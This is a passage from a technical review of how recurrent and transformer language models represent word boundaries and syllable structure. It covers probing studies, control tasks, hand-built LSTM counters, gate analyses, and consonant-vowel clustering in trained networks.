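The top-layer probe has an accuracy of 0.82 but misses 40% of the word ends. Its accuracy is close to that of a classifier that uses only the current phoneme (0.80), but its F1 is 12 points higher. The current-phoneme classifier's F1 of 0.54 is only modestly above the 0.45 obtained by marking every phoneme in these captions as a word end. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the measure and the proportion of word ends are the same.

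A probe can also find word boundaries by learning individual words. If "dog" occurs in both the training and the test text, the hidden states after its last sound will be similar in both, and a probe with a thousand weights can learn many such cases. Hahn and Baroni's balanced test ruled this out, but Gelderloos and Chrupała split their data by image, not by word, and captions of everyday photographs share much of their vocabulary.

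### Recent letters or a computed boundary

The bottom layer does about as well as a classifier given the last two phonemes and clearly worse than one given the last three. Gelderloos and Chrupała concluded that the network only partially encodes structure below the word level, and that most of this information is gone by the top layer. The top layer's accuracy is only two points above that of a classifier given just the current phoneme. Each layer adds its input to its output, which gives the phoneme's identity a direct path to the upper layers.

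In the language of "the", "cat", "car" and "sat", a linear probe can identify word ends with 100% accuracy even if the network's hidden state records only the last two letters. Labeling every "e", "r" and "t" a word end is already right for 11 of the 12 letters, and the previous letter is enough to correct the one error, the "t" in "the". The probe needs only two weights, one for "the current letter is e" and one for "the previous letter is a". Its accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the network records boundaries or just the previous letter. The probe's designers supplied the idea of a word boundary through the labels.

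Comparing a layer with n-grams slightly favours the n-grams. If the classifier has a separate feature for every pair of phonemes, it can learn that "n" followed by "d" often ends a word even if neither sound alone is informative. A linear probe can learn this only if the network has already combined the two sounds. Matching the two-phoneme classifier may therefore require some computation by the network, but far less than recognising a word. A probe that beats the four-phoneme classifier on words that neither saw in training would be stronger evidence.

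### Probing models of 31 languages

Goriely and Buttery applied Hahn and Baroni's balanced probe to transformers based on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The models read phonemes from transcripts of speech around children. The researchers removed the word boundaries from the training text but kept the boundaries between utterances. Because some languages had far less text than others, they trained four suites of models:

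| Suite | Parameters | Layers | Phonemes of text | Words (approx.) | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 400,000 | 2 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 31 |
| Small | 600,000 | 3 | 700,000 | 180,000 | 17 |
| Medium | 5 million | 6 | 1.8 million | 500,000 | 11 |
| Large | 19 million | 6 | 18 million | 5 million | 1 (English) |

Goriely and Buttery fitted the probes to the final layer and, like Hahn and Baroni, tested them on words that were not used to train them. In every language, the probe on the trained model scored significantly higher than a probe on an untrained network of the same kind. They took this to mean that the models implicitly track word boundaries because doing so helps them predict phonemes.

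Hahn and Baroni put chance at 50% because their data were balanced, but probes on untrained networks scored between 51% for French and 68% for Italian. Balancing makes word ends as common as other positions in the data, but the phonemes in the two groups can still differ. Four vowels end 84% of Italian words. If those vowels made up 48% of the phonemes in other positions, a rule that labelled them as word ends and all other phonemes as non-ends would be right in (84 + 52)/2 = 68% of cases. A probe can learn such a rule because an untrained network's random weights preserve enough information about the current phoneme.

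To check this explanation, Goriely and Buttery measured how evenly word endings are spread over the phonemes of each language by dividing the entropy of the word-final phonemes by its maximum possible value. Italian had the lowest value, 0.51, and French the highest, 0.84. Across languages, this measure correlated at −0.69 with the accuracy of the untrained probes. Some of the remaining variation is expected, because a skewed set of word endings helps a probe only if the same phonemes are less common elsewhere, and the measure ignores other positions.

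For the Tiny models, the correlation was still −0.52, but it was no longer significant in the Small and Medium suites. Goriely and Buttery read this as a sign that the embeddings contain boundary information of their own. The loss of significance is fairly weak evidence for that, because the larger suites also cover fewer languages. With 11 languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.60 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, so even an unchanged −0.52 would not have been significant. The direct comparison with untrained networks is more convincing.

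### How much text is enough

Probe accuracy rose from the Tiny to the Small suite in every language that had both, then hardly improved. Goriely and Buttery concluded that these models can learn word-like units from about 180,000 words, far fewer than Hahn and Baroni's networks were trained on. They noted that other models may need more or less.

The 180,000 words are the length of the text, not the total amount of training. Each training step used 32 chunks of 128 phonemes, and the researchers saved the model every 20,000 steps. By the first save, Tiny models had gone through their text about 800 times and Small models through theirs more than 100 times. Many of the best Tiny models came from that first save because they had already fitted their data by then. Overfitting could therefore explain part of the Tiny models' disadvantage, and the Small models also had 50% more parameters. The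 flat curve after 180,000 words is easier to interpret, but it could also reflect a limit on what a linear probe can extract from the final layer.

Another possible explanation for the probes' success is that the model was trained to predict where utterances end. A GPT-2-style model computes a score for each possible next symbol as a weighted sum of its final-layer activations, and one of the symbols here marked the end of an utterance. A linear probe on that layer could copy the weights for this symbol and threshold the resulting score. The score should be high at many word ends, for the reason that Christiansen and colleagues had exploited in their network, so the probe doesn't need a separate representation of word boundaries. Comparing the probe with this score would show how much else the probe finds.

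### Finding boundaries without labels

Goriely and Buttery also segmented the speech from the models' predictions, without a probe. As cues, they used the three measures from Al-Rfou and colleagues (entropy, surprisal and rank) and the probability of an utterance end. They tried three rules with each cue. The peak rule places a boundary where the cue is higher than at both neighbouring positions, the threshold rule where it exceeds a fixed value, and the relative rule where it has risen by more than a fixed amount since the previous position. The threshold and relative rules are not fully unsupervised, because the fixed number in each is learned.

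For each model, they reported the best F1 among the 12 combinations. The table shows the number of languages in which each cue was part of the best combination.

| Cue | Tiny | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utterance-end probability | 17 | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| Entropy | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Surprisal | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Surprisal or rank was the best cue in 13 languages, and only with the smallest models. Five of these languages also had a Small model, and in all five the best cue with that model was entropy or utterance-end probability. So with better models, the two cues that depend on which phoneme comes next did worse than the two that the model can compute before seeing it.

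The relative rule worked best most often in every suite except Large, where the only language was English. In Large, peaks in utterance-end probability worked best at all four sizes. Two peaks can't be next to each other, so the peak rule can't find both edges of a one-phoneme word. In "can I help you by opening your fingers", all four cues missed the start of "help" because "I" is a single phoneme. Three of the cues also had a tiny peak inside "fingers", which the peak rule treated like any other.

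Untrained networks again scored surprisingly well, from an F1 of 20 in Quechua to 55 in Cantonese. Word length explains most of this. Cantonese words in the data average 2.4 phonemes, so cutting after every phoneme would have a precision of about 42% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 59. In Quechua, with 6.2 phonemes per word, the same rule would give an F1 of 28. The actual scores are somewhat lower because they exclude the edges of utterances, which are always word boundaries. The correlation between word length and F1 was −0.94 for untrained networks and still −0.79 for the Small suite. A higher F1 in one language than in another therefore doesn't show that its model has learned more. Within each language, the trained models did significantly better than the untrained ones.

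The cues are useful for building tokens. Goriely and Buttery merged phonemes into larger units wherever the average cue between them was lowest, and trained a language model on the result. On a test of telling real words from invented ones, the model scored 84.4 when the cue was utterance-end probability and 81.3 when it was entropy. The standard method, which merges frequent pairs, scored 71.2. This is evidence that the cues find sensible units, but it does not show how the original model represents them.

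### Control tasks

An untrained network shows how much a probe can get from the input and the architecture. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much the probe learns by itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used that label every time the word occurred. These labels have no linguistic pattern, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

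A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control task, so almost all of its accuracy could have come from memorisation. When its hidden layer was reduced to 10 units, its accuracy fell to 80.6% on the control task but by only 0.1 points on the real task.

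Selectivity can also reveal an effect of training that barely shows in accuracy. Linear probes scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors. On the control task, they scored only 65.2% on the trained layer, compared with 75.7% on the untrained network. Individual words were harder to identify from the trained layer, so Hewitt and Liang argued that its probe must depend more on properties that emerged in training.

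*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" a single label, although the word can be a noun or a verb, so the best possible solution is pure memorisation and the task doesn't resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one probe scored 74.48% on random labels, although other tests had suggested it was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that a hidden state can't contain the answers to a random task, an assumption that is false when the state identifies the word.

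Both objections are more serious for letters. There are only 26, each with thousands of examples, so a probe could learn any random labelling of the alphabet wherever the current letter can be read from the hidden units. Control accuracy would then be close to 100%, and selectivity would be negative even for a network that tracked word boundaries quite well.

A better control for word boundaries would shuffle the real labels among all occurrences of the same letter. From the shuffled labels, a probe could learn only how often each letter ends a word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this design to control for a state's position in a chain of reasoning. The paper shuffles labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 of its main probes do better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

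In the four-word language, a probe on the network that stores two letters would get 100% with the real labels and at most 92% with labels shuffled within each letter, so it would pass. It would fail if the labels were shuffled within each pair of letters, because the last two letters fully determine the label in this language and both scores would be 100%. For real text, researchers could repeat the test with sequences of two, three and four letters and find the length at which the probe loses its advantage. Goriely and Buttery's comparison with untrained networks cannot distinguish a boundary signal from stored phonemes, because training may make the last few phonemes easier to read without producing a boundary signal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. High selectivity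 would not settle the question for word boundaries, since the hidden state also encodes recent letters.

### Probes with few units, and the trouble with weights

Restricting the probe leaves it less room to memorise. Hewitt and Liang limited their linear probe to ten weighted sums, which lowered its control accuracy from 71.2% to 64.0%. Limiting the sums doesn't help with a yes-or-no label such as "ends a word", because logistic regression already computes only one. Researchers can instead limit how many units the probe reads. Hahn and Baroni used only one unit, with a threshold on its value. A probe that small can't store a vocabulary, but its output can still reflect which letter came last, so small probes need the same controls for recent letters as large ones.

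When a probe is fitted to a whole layer, the units with the largest weights are not necessarily the ones to choose, because weights are a poor guide to what each unit represents. The simplest problem is scale, since a unit whose activations are ten times smaller needs a weight ten times larger to have the same effect. Rescaling the activations, as Gelderloos and Chrupała did, solves the scale problem.

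Redundancy is harder to deal with. If ten units carry the same boundary signal, the usual penalty on squared weights divides the weight equally among them. Each one then looks a tenth as important as it would if it were the only one, and all ten may rank below a unit that carries much less information about boundaries.

A probe can also give a large weight to a unit that carries no boundary information. Suppose unit A's activation is a boundary signal plus some variation that depends on the topic of the text, and unit B follows only the topic. The probe does best by subtracting B from A, so it gives them weights of equal size and opposite sign, although B alone is useless for finding word ends. Hahn and Baroni avoided this problem by ranking units according to their correlation with word ends, which would be zero for B. But this ranking misses units like B that help only in combination with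 others.

A new probe fitted to the ten top-ranked units can do well even if the ranking is poor. If boundary information is spread widely, ten units chosen at random might do nearly as well, so testing the ranking requires comparing the top-ranked units with random ones.

### Decodable but not used

Even a probe that passes all these controls shows only that boundary information is available, not that the network uses it. For example, a probe identified word ends with 68% accuracy in Goriely and Buttery's untrained Italian network, which had learned nothing and so could not have been using word boundaries to predict phonemes.

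The same can happen in a trained model. The Tiny models have 128 activations in their final layer. If a language has 50 symbols, including the utterance end, the prediction depends on 50 weighted sums of those activations. At least 78 of the 128 dimensions therefore have no effect on the prediction, and since this is the last layer, no later computation uses them. A probe could read a boundary signal confined to those dimensions even though the signal would not affect the model's output. Such a signal could be left over from earlier layers.

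In a recurrent network, the hidden state also feeds into the next step, so a signal that doesn't affect the current prediction may still affect later ones. A probe can't show which predictions, if any, the signal affects, because it is only given the activations. To find out, researchers have to change the signal and check whether the predictions get worse.

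## How a recurrent unit can compute where a word ends

Correlations and probes show what a unit's activation tracks, but not how a network that reads one letter at a time could produce it. A single LSTM cell can track position within a word using a few weights when the text has spaces, but this is much harder without them.

### A cell that counts letters

Each LSTM unit stores a number, its cell value $c_t$, and updates it at every character:

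$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t\tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the cell's old value stays, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of a new candidate value $g_t$ enters, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell's value passes to the activation $h_t$. Each gate takes a weighted sum of the current input and the previous hidden state, and the logistic function $\sigma$ maps that sum to a value between 0 and 1.

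The following example cell, built by hand rather than found in a trained model, counts the letters since the last space. The weighted sum for its forget gate is 5 on a letter and −5 on a space. The gate is therefore σ(5) = 0.993 on a letter, which keeps almost all of the old count, and σ(−5) = 0.007 on a space, which erases almost all of it. The other two gates stay close to 1. The candidate value is about 1 on a letter and 0 on a space, so each letter adds about 1 to the count.

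| Character read | Forget gate | Cell value | Activation | Probability of a space next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.993 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| h | 0.993 | 1.99 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| e | 0.993 | 2.98 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| space | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.003 |

The last column comes from the output weights, which turn the activations into a score for each possible next character. Here the space has a weight of 5 on this unit and a constant of −6, and all the letters together count as one alternative with a score of 0, so the probability of a space is $\sigma(5h_t - 6)$. This probability is close to zero just after a space and rises as the word gets longer.

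The activation soon stops rising because tanh flattens out. It is 0.99 after three letters and can't go above 1, so the output weights act on nearly the same value for a word of four letters as for one of ten. Adding 0.2 per letter would help, since the activation would then be 0.20 after one letter, 0.76 after five and 0.96 after ten.

This cell counts letters since the last space and recognises no words, so its value is the same after "the" as after "thr". It would still correlate with word ends. If word lengths range evenly from one to nine letters, the count averages 5 at word ends and 3.3 at other letters, and its correlation with word ends is 0.34 in a sample with equal numbers of each. The best unit in Hahn and Baroni's simple English network had a correlation of 0.40, but that network can't have contained this counter because its input had no spaces. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez's network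 did have spaces in its input, but the unit they found peaked after "it" in "its", whereas a counter would keep rising until the end of the word.

### Counters in trained networks

Being able to write such weights by hand does not mean that training will find them. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) made this point about a cell that tracks whether the text is inside quotation marks. They called writing the weights a simple exercise but said that, to their knowledge, nobody had demonstrated such a cell on real data.

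Karpathy and colleagues trained character-level models on *War and Peace* and on the source code of the Linux kernel, and found several cells that tracked specific features of the text. One started high at the beginning of each line and decayed with every character until the next line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments, or the condition of an "if" statement, and the activation of another rose with the depth of indentation. A quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters, although training carried error signals back over only 100. The researchers suspect that such cells first form on shorter stretches and then generalise to longer ones.

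The line cell most resembles the hand-built counter, but its value moves in the opposite direction. A cell could produce that pattern by jumping to a high value at a line break and letting the forget gate shrink it. A gate of 0.97 would leave 30% of the value after 40 characters and 9% after 80. The paper doesn't trace the cell to its weights, so we don't know whether the trained cell works this way. None of the cells the paper describes tracks words, and its evidence for all of them is plotted passages, with no count of how often each cell was right.

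*LSTMVis* (2016), which presents a tool for plotting hidden states, has a more controlled example. Its network read an artificial language of brackets nested up to four deep, in which each digit had to match the current depth. The hidden states changed mostly at brackets, and several seemed to follow the depth. This is also only a plotted example, but it suggests that a trained network may spread even a simple count over more than one unit.

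### Finding the end of a word without a space

In text without spaces, no single character marks where the forget gate should reset. An "e" ends "the" but not "bed", so the gate must use both the current letter and a record of the letters before it, which can only come from the previous hidden state.

A gate can combine the current letter with a record of the letters before it. Suppose one unit is 1 when the current word so far is "th" and 0 otherwise, and the gate has a weight of 10 from that unit, a weight of 10 from the letter "e", and a constant of −15. The sum is 5 if both are present, −5 if only one is, and −15 if neither is, so the gate is 0.993 at the end of "the" and close to 0 everywhere else. The "th" unit can work the same way, using the letter "h" and a unit that records whether the word began with "t". That last unit requires a signal that a word has just ended, so each boundary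 helps the network find the next, and a mistake at one can carry over to later ones.

These units trace a path through a tree of known words, starting at the root, taking one branch for each letter, and returning to the root when a word is complete. As Hahn and Baroni point out, their networks have no word list, so anything they learn about linguistic units larger than a character must be stored in the recurrent weights. The network can't give each word its own hidden unit, since the English LSTM has 3,072 units and Wikipedia has far more words. It has to share units between words, for instance by treating a common ending such as "-ion" the same way wherever it occurs.

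A single path isn't enough either, because several words may fit the same letters. In "Buttrich", the reading "but" plus a new word survives the next four letters (as in "but tricks"), and "butt" plus "rich" survives to the very end. A network that reads from left to right has to keep such parses open together and weigh them. The ideal weights follow from the rules of probability. If parse $i$ has weight $w_i$ and gives the next letter $x$ a probability of $p_i(x)$, its new weight is

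$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,p_i(x)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(x)}$$

Take a language with only the words "but", "butter" and "term", all equally likely, and a text that begins "butterm":

| Letters read | Weight of "butter" | Weight of "but" + new word | Probability that a word has just ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| but | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| butt | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| butte | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| butter | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
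| butterm | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The fourth letter makes "butter" more likely, because "butter" requires a "t" there and only one word in three begins with "t". The "m" then rules "butter" out. A perfect model of this language therefore assigns a higher probability to the false boundary after "butter" than to the real one after "but". So the peak after "but" in "Buttrich" isn't necessarily a fault in the network. We would also expect a unit that tracks a probability to have peaks of different heights, such as the weak one after "pro" in "produced".

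### A grammar learned by three hidden units

A tree of words is a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves to the next according to the symbol it reads. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, tested whether an Elman network could learn to imitate such a machine. Each of the five letters in their grammar occurred at two places and had different successors at each, so the network had to use context to predict what came next.

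The network had only three hidden units and trained on 60,000 strings of 3 to 30 letters. The researchers then gave it 70,000 random strings and counted a string as accepted if the network predicted every letter in it as a possible next letter. The network accepted all the grammatical strings, which made up 0.3% of the total, and rejected the rest. It also made correct predictions throughout strings of more than 100 letters.

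Servan-Schreiber and colleagues next compared the hidden activations at different points in a small sample of strings. The activation patterns formed groups that matched the states of the grammar, regardless of the current letter. Within each group, the patterns split further by the path that led to that state. The grammar had more states than the network had hidden units, so the network must have encoded each state as a combination of activations rather than with a single unit.

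An Elman network with 15 hidden units could use these traces of the path to count letters. It learned strings from the same grammar with a maximum length of eight letters. When a certain "V" came sixth, either "P" or "V" could follow, and the network gave them activations of 0.54 and 0.48. When the same "V" came seventh, only another "V" could follow, and the activations were 0.02 for "P" and 0.97 for "V". The network has no forget gate, so tracking length doesn't require one, at least over eight letters.

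After 100 passes through training strings from a smaller grammar, the network's hidden patterns depended almost entirely on the current letter. It did not clearly distinguish two occurrences of the same letter until around pass 700. If larger networks learn in the same order, units that respond only to particular letters, and so can be mistaken for boundary units, may be most common early in training.

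This experiment shows that a recurrent network can learn to track its place in a small structure from prediction alone, but it has two gaps as support for the word tree. The researchers reset the context units at the start of every string, so the network never had to find where one string ended and another began. In this grammar, the current state and letter together determine the next state, so the network also never had to weigh two parses against each other.

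The evidence from real words is less direct. Hahn and Baroni took German nouns and verbs ending in "-en", such as "Westen" ("west") and "stehen" ("to stand"), and trained a probe to distinguish the two classes from the hidden state after the last letter. Trained on 20 words, the probe classified 89.0% of the others correctly. For Italian words ending in "-re", accuracy was 95.0%. With a comparison network trained only to reproduce the spelling of isolated words, accuracy was 65.1% for German and 82.8% for Italian. So the state at the end of a word depends on more than the last few letters, and it groups words partly by how sentences use them. This resembles the grouping by possible continuations in the small grammar, but it doesn't establish that the network moves through anything like a tree.

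### What the gates do in trained models

The hand-built counter can be recognised by its forget gate, which, in text made of five-letter words separated by single spaces, would be above 0.9 for 83% of characters and below 0.1 for the other 17%. Karpathy and colleagues measured these two shares, which they call right and left saturation, for every gate in their models. Some forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, so their cells kept information for very long stretches. No forget gate was below 0.1 all the time. Many gates in the upper layers were above 0.9 or below 0.1 most of the time, whereas those in the bottom layer mostly stayed in between, which the researchers struggled to explain.

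This measurement covers test data rather than a selected example, but it doesn't record where in the text a gate closes. A gate that resets at spaces would have the same two shares as one that resets equally often at other characters.

The network in *Generating Chinese Classical Poems with RNN Encoder-Decoder* (Yi, Li and Sun, 2016) reads one line of a poem, character by character, and writes the next line. Chinese text has no spaces, and most words in classical poems are one or two characters long. The network uses gated recurrent units, in which the new input largely replaces the old state when the update gate is near 1 and the reset gate is near 0. Yi and colleagues averaged each gate over all units and looked at how the average changed from one character to the next. In a line about a wild goose, these changes roughly grouped together the two characters of "秋雁" ("autumn goose") and those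 of "一声" ("a cry").

Yi and colleagues describe the match between gates and word boundaries as rough, and they plotted only one pair of lines of poetry. Every line in these poems has five or seven characters, so gates that follow position in the line could produce the same plot. The encoder also reads each line in both directions and belongs to a system that generates one line from another, so it is not a plain language model.

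Speech researchers have measured gates more thoroughly, but they compared them with phoneme boundaries rather than word boundaries. In *Gate Activation Signal Analysis for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks and Its Correlation with Phoneme Boundaries*, Wang, Chung and Lee (2017) trained networks to reproduce recorded speech and placed a boundary wherever the average gate value rose most sharply. They scored the result by R-value, which penalises surplus boundaries and is 100 for a perfect segmentation.

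| Source of the boundaries | R-value |
|---|---|
| Update gate (gated recurrent units) | 82.54 |
| Conventional clustering of the sound | 81.61 |
| Forget gate (LSTM) | 79.15 |
| Reset gate (gated recurrent units) | 78.94 |
| Error of a network that predicts the next sound frame | 76.10 |
| Input gate (LSTM) | 70.75 |
| A boundary every 80 milliseconds | 62.17 |
| Output gate (LSTM) | 61.97 |

The gates that control how much of the old state is kept were best at finding phoneme boundaries, while the output gate did no better than placing boundaries at regular intervals. However, conventional clustering came within a point of the best gate without a recurrent network. One phoneme usually sounds different from the next, so a gate can find many of these boundaries just by responding to a change in the input. The letters on either side of a word boundary don't contrast in this way.

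Gates don't necessarily close at a boundary, either. *Investigating gated recurrent neural networks for speech synthesis* (2016) plots an LSTM's forget gate averaged over 256 units, and the average peaks at phoneme boundaries. So the network kept more of its memory there on average, whereas the hand-built cell erases its memory at a boundary. The network received the phoneme boundaries as part of its input, as a model trained on text with spaces receives word boundaries, so the plot illustrates how a network uses a boundary rather than how it finds one. An average can also hide units that do the opposite. But it is hard to draw definite, quantitative conclusions from reading units one at a time, and the method becomes less useful as networks grow, according to *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017).

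### Networks with a reset built in

Another approach is to build the reset into the network and measure whether it helps. In *Character-Level Language Modeling with Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks*, Hwang and Sung (2016) combined a module that runs at every character with a slower one that runs only at word boundaries, and reset the fast module at each space to erase the letters of the previous word. Trained on about 37 million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, the network reached 1.073 bits per character. Without the reset it reached 1.080, and an ordinary LSTM of similar size reached 1.132. Most of the improvement came from adding the slower module, and the reset contributed little.

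Hwang and Sung suggested training the timing signals instead of tying them to the space character. Chung, Ahn and Bengio built a network that does this in *Hierarchical Multiscale Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). Each layer except the top one has a boundary detector, which is either 0 or 1 at each character. A layer above the bottom one copies its old state until the detector below it switches on, and then makes an ordinary LSTM update. At the step after a layer's own detector switches on, the layer discards its old cell value and computes a new one, partly from the state of the layer above. The network learns where to place boundaries only from its prediction error, without boundary labels.

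Chung and colleagues plotted the detectors over passages of 270 characters. The bottom detector tended to switch on at a space or just after one, and sometimes within words, as between "tele" and "phone". They suggested that it partly relies on surprise, since many different endings can follow "tele". In one passage, the middle layer updated 56 times, once every 4.8 characters, and the top layer only 9 times. Chung and colleagues stress that the network had no explicit boundary information, but the text still contained spaces, and responding to a space takes little computation.

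Kádár, Chrupała and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Hierarchical Multiscale LSTM*, retrained the network with code from the original team and could not reproduce the word-like segments. In the versions of the model that scored between 1.25 and 1.29 bits per character, the bottom detector switched on at 31% to 64% of characters, which is far too often for word boundaries. The rate was 64% in the best-scoring version. Changing the steepness of the function behind the detector lowered the rate from 42% to 31% but left the score at 1.27.

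The best version scored 1.25, and an ordinary three-layer LSTM with the same simplified output layer scored 1.26, so the detectors added almost nothing. Kádár and colleagues also noticed that discarding the cell value doesn't fully clear a layer's memory, because the gates and the new candidate value still depend on the previous hidden state. This may be one reason why it matters so little where the detectors switch on. A network can predict well without resetting at the ends of words, even when its design makes such a reset easy.

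### From gates to weights

A full account of a boundary unit would start from the weights and explain why the unit responds as it does. Neither Kementchedjhieva and Lopez nor Hahn and Baroni gave one, and no later study seems to have given one for a recurrent character-level model.

AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives an idea of how difficult this would be. ARC has focused on recurrent networks that read a short sequence of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. It considers the 10-parameter network fully explained and the 32-parameter network more or less explained. It has not managed to explain the next one it studied closely, which has 432 parameters, 16 hidden units and an accuracy of 95.3%. The researchers found approximate formulas for five of the units, but most of the other 11 have denser connections.

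ARC also built a network by hand that does the same task with 99% accuracy, but it couldn't match most of the trained network's units to units in the hand-built one. The letter counter above has the same limitation, since training may find a different design. Describing the activations isn't enough either. One reader who worked on the problem explained 99% of the variance in four units' activations in terms of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, but still only partly understood how the weights produce this behaviour.

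ARC requires an explanation to give an estimate of the network's accuracy from its weights. For practical purposes, ARC wants that estimate to be as good as one from random sampling with the same amount of computation. Explaining one boundary unit would require less, but the recurrent layers of Hahn and Baroni's English LSTM contain about 22 million weights, some 50,000 times as many as ARC's unsolved network. A single unit in either of the upper two layers has 8,192 incoming weights.

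Networks trained to have few nonzero weights are easier to study. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines such networks one weight at a time. One unit, which detects digits in computer code, has only nine nonzero input weights. For each weight, the paper uses a language model to search for a simple rule that predicts where the weight matters. Where one weight matters depends on whether a string of text is opening or closing. Rules based only on the current token scored −0.98 for this weight, but a rule that could also use the previous eight tokens scored +0.83, well above the paper's threshold for calling a weight interpretable.

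A boundary unit presents the same difficulty, because whether a "t" ends a word also depends on the letters before it. Researchers could train a sparse recurrent model on text without spaces, find its boundary unit, and trace the few remaining weights back to see whether the unit's input depends on whole words, shared endings such as "-ion", or just the last two or three letters.

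## Consonants, vowels and syllable structure in hidden states

Syllable structure, like word structure, helps a model predict the next character. Consonants and vowels tend to alternate, and they form syllables, groups of sounds around a peak that is usually a vowel. A model's hidden state could differ between consonants and vowels. It could also record the current letter's position in its syllable, such as whether a consonant comes before or after the vowel. Or a single unit could mark the edges of syllables, as boundary units do for words.

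There is good evidence that recurrent networks separate consonants from vowels, but most of it comes from networks that do tasks other than predicting the next character. The evidence that recurrent networks track position in a syllable is indirect. No study seems to have shown a unit that marks syllable edges in a character-level language model.

### Predicting that a consonant is due

Before his simulation with words, Elman trained a network on an artificial language with three syllables, "ba", "dii" and "guuu". He put 1,000 consonants in random order and added each one's vowels after it, which gave strings like "diibaguuuba". The network had 20 hidden units and went through the sequence 200 times, predicting the next letter at each step. Elman then tested it on a new sequence built in the same way.

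The error was low for vowels and high for consonants. This is what we would expect, since each consonant determines which vowel follows and how often, while the next consonant is random. But Elman had coded each letter as six bits that stood for features of speech sounds, so he could also examine the error on each feature:

| Letter | Consonant | Vowel | Interrupted | High | Back | Voiced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
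| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| d | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| g | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| i | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| u | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network could predict that a consonant was coming, but not which one. The error on the "consonant" bit stayed low even where the network could not predict the letter, while the error on the "high" bit was much larger. All three consonants have a 1 for "consonant", but only "d" has a 1 for "high". When a consonant is due, the best possible output for "high" is therefore 1/3, which is off by 1/3 for "b" and "g" and by 2/3 for "d".

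To do this, it had to keep track of its place in the syllable, because a consonant follows the third "u" after a "g" but not the first or second. In this language, a model that uses only the last letter has an average entropy of 1.06 bits per letter, and also counting the vowels halves that to 0.53.

Each of the first three bits in the letter codes separates consonants from vowels perfectly, so the simulation doesn't show that a network can discover the distinction. Elman avoided this problem in the word simulation by giving each letter a random code. The syllable simulation also can't distinguish syllables from words, since each syllable is a complete unit that recurs in random order, just as words do. The output for the "consonant" bit amounts to a detector of syllable ends, but Elman built that output in and trained it directly. He didn't report what the hidden units did in this simulation.

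### Classes that emerge from sequences

A network that repeats English words is better evidence, because its input represented each phoneme as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate which were vowels. In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025) trained two connected LSTMs with 128 units each. The encoder reads a word one phoneme at a time, and the decoder starts from the encoder's final state and outputs the phonemes in the same order. They trained the network on the 30,000 most frequent English words, sampled by frequency. After training, it correctly repeated all of these words and 97.25% of a set of invented ones. It isn't a language model, because it has to retain what it reads rather than predict what comes next.

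Dager and colleagues gave the encoder each of 39 phonemes by itself and measured the distances between the resulting hidden states. A clustering algorithm with no information about phoneme classes divided the states into two large groups, consonants and vowels. Among the consonants, /p/, /b/ and /k/ were close together. The network had never received any sound, so these groups must come from the order of phonemes in words. Vowels mostly occur next to consonants, and one vowel can often replace another in the same context.

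These measurements cover only phonemes presented alone. Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, examined the same network while it read whole words. They combined the encoder's 128 activations and 128 cell values into one state $z$ and calculated how much each phoneme changed it:

$$\Delta z_i = z_i - z_{i-1}$$

They compared the directions of these updates by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Two consonants or two vowels tended to change the state in similar directions, while the updates for a consonant and a vowel were nearly at right angles. So the separation also holds in the middle of words, but this doesn't independently confirm the clustering result because both studies analysed a single trained network.

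Similar groups appear in a network that learned from sound. Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała (2017), in *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech*, studied a model with five recurrent layers that matches spoken captions to images. When they clustered the average activations of the first recurrent layer, the groups largely matched linguists' classes, although some vowels spoken with rounded lips ended up near /b/ and /g/. This is weaker evidence that sequence statistics alone can produce the classes, because phonemes of the same class often sound alike, and the distances between phonemes in every layer correlated with their distances in the sound input.

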